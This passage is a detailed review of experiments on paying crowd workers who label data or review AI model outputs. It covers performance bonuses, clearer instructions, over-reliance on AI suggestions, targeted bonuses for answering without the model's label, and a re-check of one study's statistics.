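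- **Size.** A bonus of 5 cents did little or nothing. Across the range from no bonus to a dollar, an extra dollar went with 1.4 more mistakes found, and most of the improvement came before the bonus reached its largest size.

The result for small bonuses helps to explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found little difference in quality between most of the 14 financial and social incentives they compared on Mechanical Turk. Four of the incentives were performance bonuses or penalties, but only 3 cents was at stake, on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Of the two schemes that did improve quality, one penalised workers for disagreeing with others, and the other rewarded them partly for predicting how others would answer. Because so little money was at stake, thinking about other people's answers probably helped more than the money did.

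Ho and colleagues also wanted to know on which tasks a bonus can improve people's work. They call a task *effort-responsive* if a person can do it better by trying harder. They tested four tasks for this by checking whether, among workers who had no bonus, those who took longer also did better.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 performance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | More mistakes found |
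| Judging whether two pictures are identical | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | More right answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear relation | No clear improvement |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear relation | No clear improvement |

Bonuses did not improve accuracy on two of the tasks, for different reasons. People copying handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. People transcribing speech got only 75.4% right, but three different bonus targets made no difference. A bonus does not help people who cannot make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

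Reviewing a model's labels can involve both kinds of task, like the misspelt figures and the reporting rules in the greenhouse-gas experiment. Overall accuracy can also hide the benefit of careful review, because accepting every label from a good model already gives a high score. An employer who wants to know whether effort helps should therefore compare reviewing time with the share of wrong labels caught.

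Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, and plotting the time workers take against the quality of their work. This is cheap and sensible, but the plot can mislead. People who take longer may be more able or more conscientious, in which case paying others to slow down would not make them as good. Weaker workers may also take longer because they are struggling, which would hide a real benefit from effort. Randomly offering the bonus to half the workers in the pilot would measure its effect more directly.

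### Belief in the payment rule

Ho and colleagues told half the proofreaders in the main experiment that they would be paid as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The researchers conclude that workers normally treat a fixed payment as if it depended on quality, because the employer might reject poor work. The guarantee made little difference to workers offered a performance bonus, perhaps because anyone who met the 75% target could be confident of approval.

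To capture this, they add the worker's own beliefs to the usual economic model. If *B* is the base payment and *R* the bonus, a worker chooses how carefully to work by weighing

B × (believed chance of approval) + R × (believed chance of the bonus) − c

Suppose the base payment is 50 cents, and a worker thinks careful work would raise the chance of approval from 80% to 95% and the chance of a bonus from 20% to 70%. With no bonus, careful work adds 7.5 cents to the worker's expected pay. A $1 bonus raises that to 57.5 cents, so it changes the behaviour of anyone who would need between 7.5 and 57.5 cents to take the extra care. A 5-cent bonus raises it only to 10 cents and will change very few people's behaviour.

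A bonus works only if three conditions hold. A reasonable amount of extra effort has to improve the answer, or careful work will not raise the worker's chance of earning the bonus. The worker has to believe that the employer can tell good work from bad and will reward good work. And the worker must not already be careful for other reasons, such as interest in the task or fear of having work rejected, because then the employer is paying for care it would have received anyway.

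The model also offers a possible reason why higher flat pay improved the proofreading, although it had not helped in Mason and Watts's experiment. A worker who fears rejection has more to lose when the payment is larger. But Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The differences they report imply that even workers with the guarantee, who had almost nothing to fear, found about 1.5 more mistakes because of the unconditional dollar. Either these workers did not trust the guarantee or they worked harder for another reason, such as gratitude.

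The picture experiment tested whether workers do better out of gratitude for an unexpected raise. Some workers knew from the start that they would earn $1.50, while others accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers who earned only 50 cents, and the surprise made no difference. People may still work harder for an employer who pays well, even when they expect the pay. Workers offered a performance bonus did better than both groups, so making the extra dollar depend on results had an effect beyond that of generous pay.

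### How money can weaken other motives

A bonus can also do harm if it displaces a stronger reason for working. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Students who were paid well for each right answer did better than unpaid students, but those who were paid very little did worse. A common explanation is that the small payment made students see the test as a badly paid job rather than a challenge.

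In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) report a related pattern among Mechanical Turk workers who answered an IQ questionnaire. The workers performed worse when the payment was either too small or too large. They performed better when wrong answers could damage their reputation, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding that the threat of rejection encourages care.

This risk is probably smaller for routine labelling. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reviews three analyses that pool many earlier experiments. All three found that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting tasks, but they disagree about interesting ones. Incentives may affect a specialist who cares about the material differently from someone sorting hundreds of similar images, and most of these experiments used tasks more like the image sorting.

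### A bonus compared with clearer instructions

Laux and colleagues compared the effect of a bonus with that of better instructions. They asked 307 people recruited through Prolific to decide whether the building entrance in each of 100 photographs was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group received full rules on steps, doorsills and ramps, including a requirement that every ramp have a handrail. Another received a shorter version that left out some details. A third received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

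The full rules raised accuracy much more than the bonus did. Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the shorter ones and 74.9% with the general standard. It was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, and the bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7% with the bonus. Extra effort seems to have helped more when people knew what to look for, since those who took longer over each image were more accurate only if they had the full rules.

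The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide the right answers. Someone without them could be marked wrong for approving a ramp with no handrail, even though their instructions didn't mention handrails. But employers need labels that follow their own definition, and a bonus can't help workers guess a definition they haven't seen.

The bonus affected the time people spent more than their accuracy. Workers who could earn it spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds, compared with 2.47 for the others) and were about two percentage points more accurate. The payment rule gave them only a modest reason to improve. Raising accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% increases a worker's chance of passing the ten-answer test from 62% to 68%, which is worth about 17 pence to the worker. If everyone had the average accuracy, the employer would pay about £2 per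 person in bonuses for two more correct labels in 100, or roughly £1 for each extra correct label. Most of that money would go to people who would have passed anyway.

It is less clear how large the £3 bonus was relative to ordinary pay. The instructions gave the base rate as £4.50 an hour, but the paper elsewhere describes £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, which took 4.68 minutes on average. If £4.50 was the hourly rate, the bonus was more than eight times the base pay, and if it was the payment for the whole study, the bonus was two-thirds of the base pay. Either way, the bonus was large enough to notice, so the weak response more likely reflects the difficulty of the task or the low marginal reward.

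### Rejected work and how contractors earn money now

Threatening to reject work costs an employer nothing, but if the approval policy is unclear, the threat can drive away conscientious workers, who worry most about their mistakes. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped looking for planets, many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared that a rejection would lower their approval rating, and others did not want to hand in bad data. Workers also said they did only a little work for an unfamiliar employer until they knew how it treated submissions. Employers would probably keep more conscientious workers if they explained in advance how they would judge the work and showed workers their mistakes.

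Many people who now label data for AI companies earn an hourly rate from an intermediary instead of a few cents per task. The rates vary widely with the worker's expertise and country. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that Kenyan workers labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour. They calculate that a two-thirds bonus would add little more than a dollar an hour.

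Hourly pay should in principle remove the reward for rushing, as a per-minute rate did for the planet hunters. But some clients limit the time they pay for, as the contractor who spoke to bianet described. If a client pays £24 an hour but for at most 15 seconds per item, a reviewer earns no more than 10 pence an item. A reviewer who needs 48 seconds per item is then in effect on a piece rate, and earns at most £7.50 an hour.

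## Accuracy bonuses for reviewers who see the model's label

Two experiments from 2025 offered reviewers an accuracy bonus, one for reviewing figures from company reports and the other for checking facts. Neither found a detectable improvement in overall accuracy. There was reason to think a bonus might do more good in review than in labeling from scratch, because a reviewer can accept the model's label without thinking, while a worker who labels from scratch has to come up with some answer.

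### A small bonus for the best reviewers

The larger experiment, by Beck and colleagues, used greenhouse-gas tables. Through Prolific, 2,784 people in the United States each reviewed ten tables for £1.95. The researchers supplied the values that "the AI" had supposedly read from the tables, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar material. Experts had already determined the correct values.

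The researchers varied three features of the task, which gave eight groups. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they clicked "Incorrect", while the others only had to click. Half saw three correct labels at the start, and the rest saw three incorrect ones. Half read just before they began that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. In every group, four of these had a wrong label and three had a correct one. A participant would have scored 43% by accepting every label and 57% by rejecting every label. Participants averaged about 67%.

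The bonus had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, the number of corrections, missed errors or needless corrections. People who could earn it changed slightly more labels, including some that were already right, but the difference was too small to matter. The bonus also made no meaningful difference when the researchers allowed its effect to vary with the other two changes.

With so many participants, this result rules out a large effect. The typing requirement changed accuracy by about two percentage points, and a simple comparison between halves of the same sample could detect that. A bonus effect of three points or more would probably have been detected too, but an effect of one point could easily have been missed.

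But the bonus was a weak incentive. One person in ten received 75 pence, so the offer was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, or less than 4% of the base payment. Participants spent about nine minutes on the ten tables, so at the base rate of pay, 7.5 pence covers roughly 20 seconds of extra work across all ten.

Careful participants also had only a limited chance of winning the bonus. Judging by how often participants got each kind of table right, a place in the top 10% probably required at least six right answers out of seven. Most people got two of the tables wrong, and a score of six required getting at least one of those two right. A participant who checked every digit but did not understand the reporting rules would usually have missed the bonus. Participants could not have known this in advance, but they may have ignored the bonus because finishing in "the top 10%" sounded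 unlikely.

### What made a difference to the reviewers

The typing requirement changed people's behaviour more than the bonus did. Participants who had to type the right value corrected fewer labels, missed more errors and made fewer needless corrections. In their preprint, Beck and colleagues report two results for overall accuracy. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a statistically significant gain. In a regression that also adjusted for participants' characteristics, attitudes and time spent, accuracy did not change. In the abstract of the version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they report fewer corrections and more missed errors, and make no claim about accuracy. The safest reading is that typing led people to make fewer needless corrections but miss more errors, with little net effect on accuracy for this set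 of tables.

It is easy to see why typing would discourage corrections. Checking is worthwhile under a bonus if p × q × R ≥ c, but a reviewer who has to write a correction faces a further cost, *k*, each time they object. The condition then becomes

p × q × (R − k) ≥ c

If *k* is larger than *R*, a reviewer who has already spotted an error is better off saying nothing. Requiring a correction can also prevent mistakes, since a reviewer with a vague suspicion may look for the right value, find that the model's label was right, and accept it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong labels and another correct them. Reviewers could then object without having to find the right value, but they would no longer discover for themselves that a vague suspicion was wrong.

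People treated the other seven labels about the same whether the first three were right or wrong. Three tables may be too few to change a person's view of a system, or people may have judged each table on its own. The experiment was too short to show whether reviewers become careless after hundreds of good labels.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views corrected more labels, missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more needless corrections. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

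This finding is not a good reason to hire sceptics. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The unusual mix of labels also favoured them, because four of the seven scored labels were wrong and a tendency to object usually helped. If only 5% of a model's labels are wrong, wrongly changing an extra 1% of the correct labels lowers accuracy as much as missing an extra 19% of the wrong ones. The sceptics could then easily score worse than the enthusiasts.

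The largest differences were between kinds of table:

| What the reviewer had to notice | Share who judged the label correctly |
|---|---|
| Two digits confused or a figure misspelt | 82% |
| A real figure taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the reporting rules | 31% |
| A right figure that only looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

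A digit error can be as small as 523 in place of 533, an example from slides for an AAPOR (2026) short course on survey research, but anyone can find it by comparing the two numbers. The last row of the table comes from a BlackBerry report. To see that its label was right, a reviewer had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the local grid and the other on the company's energy contracts.

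The relationship between time and accuracy is less clear. People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They spent about as long on wrong labels as on right ones, and about as long on tables they misjudged as on tables they judged correctly. Total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. Yet when the researchers divided people into four groups by time and controlled for their other characteristics, slower people were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also made more needless corrections.

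A few people who left the page open while doing something else could explain the discrepancy, because their very long recorded times can hide a pattern in a simple correlation. More effort therefore seems to improve accuracy on this task at least somewhat, unless the slower reviewers were just better at it.

### A larger bonus for checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In their Google DeepMind study, Prolific workers judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

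The study also used an AI fact-checker built from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the verdicts agreed. It was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided worker. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. The results below concern those 280 sentences, which are the ones an employer would most want a person to check.

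Some groups saw only the AI's search results, while others also saw some combination of its quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. One group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. The only form of help that significantly raised accuracy was showing the search results and selected quotations without the AI's conclusions.

The researchers repeated three of these arrangements with a bonus. Workers earned an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The unaided workers saw no AI output, so their results show the bonus's effect when there was no suggestion to follow.

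| What workers saw | Bonus | Overall accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | No | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| No AI output | Yes | 68.9% | About 70% | 67.1% |
| Search results and quotations | No | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | No | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. A chart caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy without a bonus as 69.3%, which looks like a mistake because the breakdown in the table implies 67.4%.

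The bonus made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three arrangements. With it, unaided workers were 1.6 percentage points more accurate, workers who saw search results and quotations were 0.9 points less accurate (72.4%), and those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were slightly less accurate. These results are less precise than those from the greenhouse-gas tables because the main experiments averaged only 72 people each. The margin of error for unaided workers was about five points either way, so the bonus could have had a useful effect that the researchers failed to detect. Jain and colleagues ran the two assisted versions with a bonus a week after the versions without one, so the difference in timing could also have affected those comparisons.

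The one sign of improvement was among unaided workers, whose accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. These workers had not seen the AI's verdicts, so the sentences it got wrong were simply ones that people also found hard. The gain was barely significant at the 5% level and was one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

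The bonus did not reduce over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues measured by comparing assisted and unaided workers on the sentences where the AI was wrong. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided workers when both groups could earn the bonus. The researchers' estimates imply that workers with this help judged between 40% and 45% of these sentences correctly, with or without the bonus. Unaided workers did better on the same sentences when they could earn the bonus, so the gap did not close.

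### Why the bonuses did so little

Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach, that people may already have been doing their best, or that the task may have been too hard. These explanations lead to different predictions about what a larger bonus would do and how people would spend their time.

A bonus that is too weak should barely change people's behaviour, and a stronger one should work better. That fits the greenhouse-gas experiment, where an offer worth 7.5 pence changed almost nothing. Beck and colleagues do not report whether people with the bonus took longer than people without it, which would be useful to know.

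That explanation is less convincing for the fact-checking result. The bonus there could double an hour's pay, and workers slowed down when they could earn it, so they evidently noticed it. They also stood to gain from better work. Suppose a worker rates 14 sentences in an hour, about the average, and is right 70% of the time in the long run. The worker then has about a 16% chance of reaching the 80% target. Raising accuracy to 75% would lift that chance to 28%, an increase worth about an eighth of an hour's pay. That is a modest reward for a five-point improvement, but far more than the greenhouse-gas reviewers could expect.

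It seems likely that most people made a reasonable effort for their base pay and saved effort where they could do so easily. If they had already been trying as hard as they could, a bonus should have changed neither their accuracy nor the time they took. Some evidence from the greenhouse-gas tables suggests that people were trying that hard. Participants often took longer than the researchers had expected, some wrote to say that they found the work interesting, and few seemed to be clicking the same answer regardless of the table. Prolific also lets researchers reject poor work, so even a flat payment gave people some reason to be careful. But participants corrected fewer labels when a correction involved typing a number, which they would not have done if they were giving their full effort. The fact-checkers also slowed down when offered a bonus, so they could not already have been taking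 all the time they were willing to take.

If skill limits accuracy, extra effort should take more time without making people much more accurate, while practice or better information should help. The fact-checking results largely fit this pattern. Showing quotations raised accuracy by six points without any bonus. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1% in a later round, which drew on the same pool of workers after they had had more practice. That gain was several times the gain from the bonus, though the workers who took part in the later round may have differed in other ways too.

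A lack of skill cannot fully explain the greenhouse-gas result, because reviewers could have caught more errors by trying harder. Almost everyone can compare two numbers, yet reviewers missed nearly one in five digit errors and about a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. If the bonus had led them to catch ten percentage points more of these three kinds of error, overall accuracy would have risen by about four points, and the experiment would probably have detected the increase.

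Workers who saw the AI's verdicts may also have over-relied on them because they believed the AI was more accurate than they were. An accuracy bonus rewards people for choosing the answer they think is most likely to be right, so people who trust the AI's judgment over their own have a reason to follow it. A larger bonus does not correct a mistaken belief about who is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues had warned workers that the AI could be wrong, but workers could still have spent longer reading a fluent explanation with citations because of the bonus and become more convinced of the wrong answer. That would explain why the bonus slowed their work without reducing over-reliance, though the experiment did not measure what people believed.

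The evidence best supports a different explanation for each result. The greenhouse-gas bonus was probably too weak to change much. The fact-checkers seem to have spent more time in response to their larger bonus, but to have lacked the skill or information to get many more answers right. Unusually strong effort for flat pay could explain only part of either result.

In both experiments, the model was also wrong more often than in ordinary review. More than half of the scored greenhouse-gas labels were wrong, as were about 40% of the AI's verdicts on the difficult sentences. With a better model, the same bonus would give reviewers less reason to check, but they would probably be less attentive to begin with, so an incentive could help more. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

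### How researchers choose what to pay

Earlier experiments with AI advice do not settle the question either. Jain and colleagues cite one by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which larger rewards for accuracy reduced over-reliance. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, cite another in which the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, though it tested only a narrow range of amounts. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the trust people feel or report can stay the same while their willingness to check the model changes.

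Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI help, all with crowd workers and none later than November 2023. Of these, 83 stated the base pay and 52 mentioned a bonus, but researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained them. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and eight did not mention payment at all.

If a study pays two groups the same flat rate but presents the AI's advice to them differently, a difference in how much they rely on it is still good evidence about the effect of the presentation. The amount of over-reliance is less certain, because people with more at stake might have checked more often. An employer who pays for accuracy might see less over-reliance than a study with flat pay, or about as much if the DeepMind result is typical.

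A bonus also has to be clear and credible to affect anyone. Only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers explained their payment scheme to participants. In one case, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. Participants only learned this later, so it should not have changed their work in that study, but crowd workers who take part in many studies may learn to discount such promises. If participants misunderstand a bonus or doubt that it exists, a null result is weak evidence about the effect of a bonus they understand and trust.

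Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what behaviour a bonus should encourage, test the amounts in a pilot, and ask participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them. They also consider paying extra for right answers on items where the AI is wrong. In a study of how people naturally use AI, that bonus would encourage the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. This isn't a problem for an employer, whose reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, but an employer can pay the bonus only on items where the right answer is already known.

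Their advice about exit questions would have helped both bonus experiments, because asking reviewers whether the target seemed attainable could help to distinguish a weak incentive from a lack of skill. Offering several sizes of bonus would help more. If accuracy rose with the size of the bonus, the smaller bonuses were probably too weak. If only the time spent rose, the reviewers probably needed clearer rules, better evidence or more practice. Researchers should also report results separately for each type of error.

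## Bonuses for answering without the model's label

An ordinary accuracy bonus pays the same for a correct label whether the reviewer worked it out or accepted the model's suggestion. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, such a bonus did not reduce over-reliance. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus that reviewers earn only if they choose to solve an item alone and get it right. A reviewer who accepts a correct model label still receives the usual reward but no bonus.

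### How large the bonus has to be

Call the bonus θ, and add it to the earlier comparison between the model's chance of being right (P_AI) and the person's (P_H). Accepting is worth the same as before, but solving is now worth

P_H × (R + θ) − (1 − P_H) × L − c

Accepting pays at least as well whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − c)/(R + L)

The effort cost lowers this threshold and the bonus raises it. They cancel out when θ = c/P_H. The reviewer then accepts only labels at least as likely to be right as their own answer. The bonus has to be larger than *c* because a reviewer who solves an item always makes the effort but gets the bonus only when right.

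The reviewer in the earlier example earned 6 pence per right label and was right 90% of the time for a penny's effort. A bonus of 1.11 pence (1 divided by 0.9) raises this reviewer's threshold for accepting a label from 73.3% to 90%. If a label is 80% likely to be right, accepting it is still worth 4.8 pence, but solving the item is now worth 5.4 pence, up from 4.4.

In theory, this scheme is cheap because the average bonus on an item the reviewer solves exactly compensates for the effort. The bonus formula also doesn't include the model's error rate, so the bonus need not grow as the model improves. The theorems of Yin and colleagues don't apply to this scheme because the bonus depends on whether the reviewer chose to accept the model's label or solve the item, and not only on accuracy.

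The right bonus varies between people and items. Someone who is right only half the time needs a bonus of 2 pence for the same penny of effort. If the employer offers everyone 2 pence, the reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a threshold of 103%, and should refuse even a label that is certain to be right. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a model of workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check. Small differences in checking ability can lead workers to make different choices, and changing their incentives can make the outcome better or worse for the employer.

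### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the model's label, its confidence on a four-step scale and any bonus on offer, then chose to accept the label or solve the image themselves. If they chose to solve it, the label disappeared and they saw a grid of all 16 categories.

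The researchers picked the images using earlier answers from human annotators. People and the model did about equally well on ten of them, the model did better on another ten, and people did better on the rest. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The three groups, of 60 people each, differed in what a right answer paid:

| Group | Accepted the model's label | Solved the item |
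|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Same bonus on every image | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p on the 15 images where the model's confidence was below 50%, 3p on the rest |

The main results were:

| Measure | No bonus | Same bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
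| Accuracy on images where people beat the model | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Solved, but gave the model's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

People responded to the bonus. The targeted group accepted 10.1% of labels on images that carried a bonus and 45.2% on images that did not. Both bonus groups also earned less for accepting a right label than the group with no bonus. This cannot explain the fall in acceptance, because according to the formula, halving the basic reward should by itself make people accept more labels.

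The bonus was probably too large. The researchers did not know *c*, so they could not use the formula to set the bonus. Instead, they assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds, and chose 3 pence so that always solving and always accepting would pay the same. But the group with the same bonus on every image solved most of them and completed about 27, which means 11 seconds or less per image. Someone who got half the images right would earn 81 pence by solving 27, but 45 pence by accepting all 30 labels.

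The targeted bonus also reduced acceptance on images where the model did better than people, which were not meant to carry a bonus. The group offered the targeted bonus accepted 52.3% of labels on these images, compared with 73.4% in the group with no bonus. According to the formula, they should have accepted more, because they had a lower reward and no bonus on these images. Perhaps the bonuses on other images gave participants the impression that the researchers wanted them to answer without the model's label.

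The targeted bonus also seems to have made the work harder. Participants who were offered it rated their mental effort at about 4.6 on average on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 4.2 for those with no bonus. They also completed fewer images than the other two groups, although only the difference between the two bonus groups was statistically clear. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 16.3 correct labels per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the same bonus on every image and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. An employer with many items to label might therefore get fewer correct labels per hour from a targeted bonus, even if each label were slightly more reliable.

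### Copying the model to collect the bonus

The accept-or-solve model comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). In this model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation without effort or works to solve the task. If solving earns a bonus, people can also click "solve" and then give the model's answer. This was easy in the experiment because participants had just seen the label and only had to remember one word. They received the bonus for any right answer after choosing to solve, even if it matched the model's.

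Copying defeats much of the bonus's purpose. In the example with a bonus of 1.11 pence and a label 80% likely to be right, accepting is worth 4.8 pence, honest solving 5.4 pence, and copying 5.7 pence if the extra clicks take no effort. Copying is worth more than honest solving for any label at least 76% likely to be right, so the reviewer relies on the model almost as much as without the bonus.

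People solved an image and gave the model's answer 17.3% of the time with no bonus and 45.4% of the time with the same bonus on every image. Not all of this was copying, because people who solve an image honestly often reach the model's answer. One participant described taking the bonus when they were "pretty sure and the AI backed it up". That person had formed their own opinion, but the employer still paid extra for a label it would have got anyway.

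The accuracy figures also suggest that the model's label influenced many "solved" answers. If the model was right on all ten images where it did better than people, as the selection method implies, then only about 30% of the solved answers on those images were right in the group with no bonus, compared with about 77% in the group with the same bonus on every image. The bonus is unlikely to have made people that much better at recognising distorted photographs. More probably, they solved images when they already believed the model's label. The figure was about 73% in the targeted group, which had no bonus on these images, so habit or a wish to double-check may also have played a part. These are rough estimates, because the researchers weighted participants one way to calculate acceptance and another way to calculate accuracy.

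Targeting the bonus reduces copying because it removes the bonus from images where the model's label is most likely to be right. Suppose a label is 90% likely to be right. If every image carries the same bonus, a reviewer earns 2.7 pence on average by accepting the label and 5.4 pence by copying it to get the bonus. With the targeted bonus, the reviewer earns 2.7 pence either way. Copying is also less attractive on images where the targeted bonus applies, because the label is probably wrong. If the label is 30% likely to be right and the reviewer's own answer is 60% likely to be right, copying earns 2.7 pence on average, while answering honestly earns 5.4 pence but takes more effort.

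Without targeting, workers are more tempted to copy the model's label as the model improves, because copying earns the bonus whenever the model is right. If everyone clicks "solve" on every item, the bonus again depends only on accuracy, and Yin and colleagues' results apply.

### Which results survive a check of the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy are highly significant, but their own effect sizes suggest otherwise. An effect size *d* expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread between individuals. The statistic *t* measures how large the difference is compared with what chance would produce. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the relationship between them for two separate groups of sizes n₁ and n₂:

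d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 60 people in each group, *t* should be about 5.5 times *d*. *t* needs to be at least about 2 to pass the usual 5% threshold, or about 2.3 with the correction Holstein and colleagues apply for two comparisons.

| Comparison | *d* | Reported *t* | *t* implied by 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same bonus on every image against none | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
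| Accuracy, targeted bonus against none | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people beat the model, targeted against none | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Labels accepted, same bonus on every image against none | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Labels accepted, targeted bonus against none | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Giving the model's answer, same bonus on every image against none | 1.68 | 42.8 | 9.2 |
| Giving the model's answer, same bonus on every image against targeted | 0.75 | 19.4 | 4.1 |

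The weighting probably explains the discrepancy. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results they considered more precise. Their appendix gives the weight as n/(p(1 − p)), where *n* is the number of images a person completed and *p* is that person's score. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109, so 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. The weighted *t*-test in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, treats the total weight as the number of observations. It would therefore treat each group as about 6,500 people, although 60 people can make at most 1,800 judgements. This would make *t* about ten times too large, which matches the accuracy results. The paper does not name the software used for its tests, so this is an inference.

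The fall in acceptance still clearly holds after the correction, as does the increase in solved answers that match the model's. But the weighting exaggerates the fall, because it gives more weight to people who accepted almost everything or almost nothing. A plain average over the three types of image gives acceptance rates of about 48% with no bonus, 21% with the same bonus on every image and 33% with the targeted bonus. By this measure, the targeted bonus lowers acceptance by about 15 percentage points instead of 31, which is still substantial.

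The overall differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good reason to believe that the same bonus on every image made the labels worse, or that the targeted bonus made them better. If the three types of image counted equally, the targeted group would be about four points ahead of the group with no bonus, instead of one, but even that difference would not quite be statistically significant with 60 people per group.

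The gain of 7.4 points on images where people beat the model is more promising, since the bonus was meant to improve accuracy on those images, but it is too uncertain to rely on. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on images that carried the bonus and by 1.0 on the others, and neither gain is distinguishable from zero. These figures don't clearly support the argument by Holstein and colleagues that the bonus worked by directing effort, which they base on accuracy having risen significantly only on images that carried it. A repeat of the experiment would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.25, and about 2,000 per group for *d* = 0.09.

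### What an employer would need

A targeted bonus depends on *calibrated* confidence scores, meaning that about 70% of the labels scored 70% are right. Holstein and colleagues warn that calibration methods work better for some models and subjects than for others. If a wrong label has a high score, it carries no bonus, and reviewers have little reason to question it.

The right cut-off depends on both the model and the reviewer. A threshold of 50% suited images that the model got wrong about half the time, but a model with a 5% error rate will rarely be less than 50% confident. The employer should compare the model's confidence with the reviewer's own chance of being right. A specialist who is right 95% of the time should solve an item even when the model is 80% confident, while someone who is right 40% of the time may add little on an item where the model is 45% confident.

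An employer with scores this good could also drop the bonus, send people the uncertain items without a label, and accept the model's label on the rest. A similar arrangement worked best in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The bonus would help only if reviewers could tell from the item itself when to distrust a label the model was confident in.

To prevent copying, the employer has to keep the label hidden until the reviewer has answered or given up the bonus. The reviewer could decide whether to solve the item after seeing only the item and the model's confidence. However, an absurd label is often the clearest sign that the model has failed, and a reviewer who can't see the label loses that warning. Hiding the label also doesn't stop someone who works at home from asking another AI system for the answer.

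Finally, the employer must know whether the solved answer is right, as the researchers did for every image. If the employer knows the answer to only one solved item in ten, the 1.11 pence in the example becomes 11.1 pence. Holstein and colleagues suggest that such bonuses could suit medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, because organisations in these fields log individual decisions and can often see later how they turned out. The scheme is harder to use where the right answer is a matter of opinion or takes a long time to emerge.

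## Test questions and planted errors

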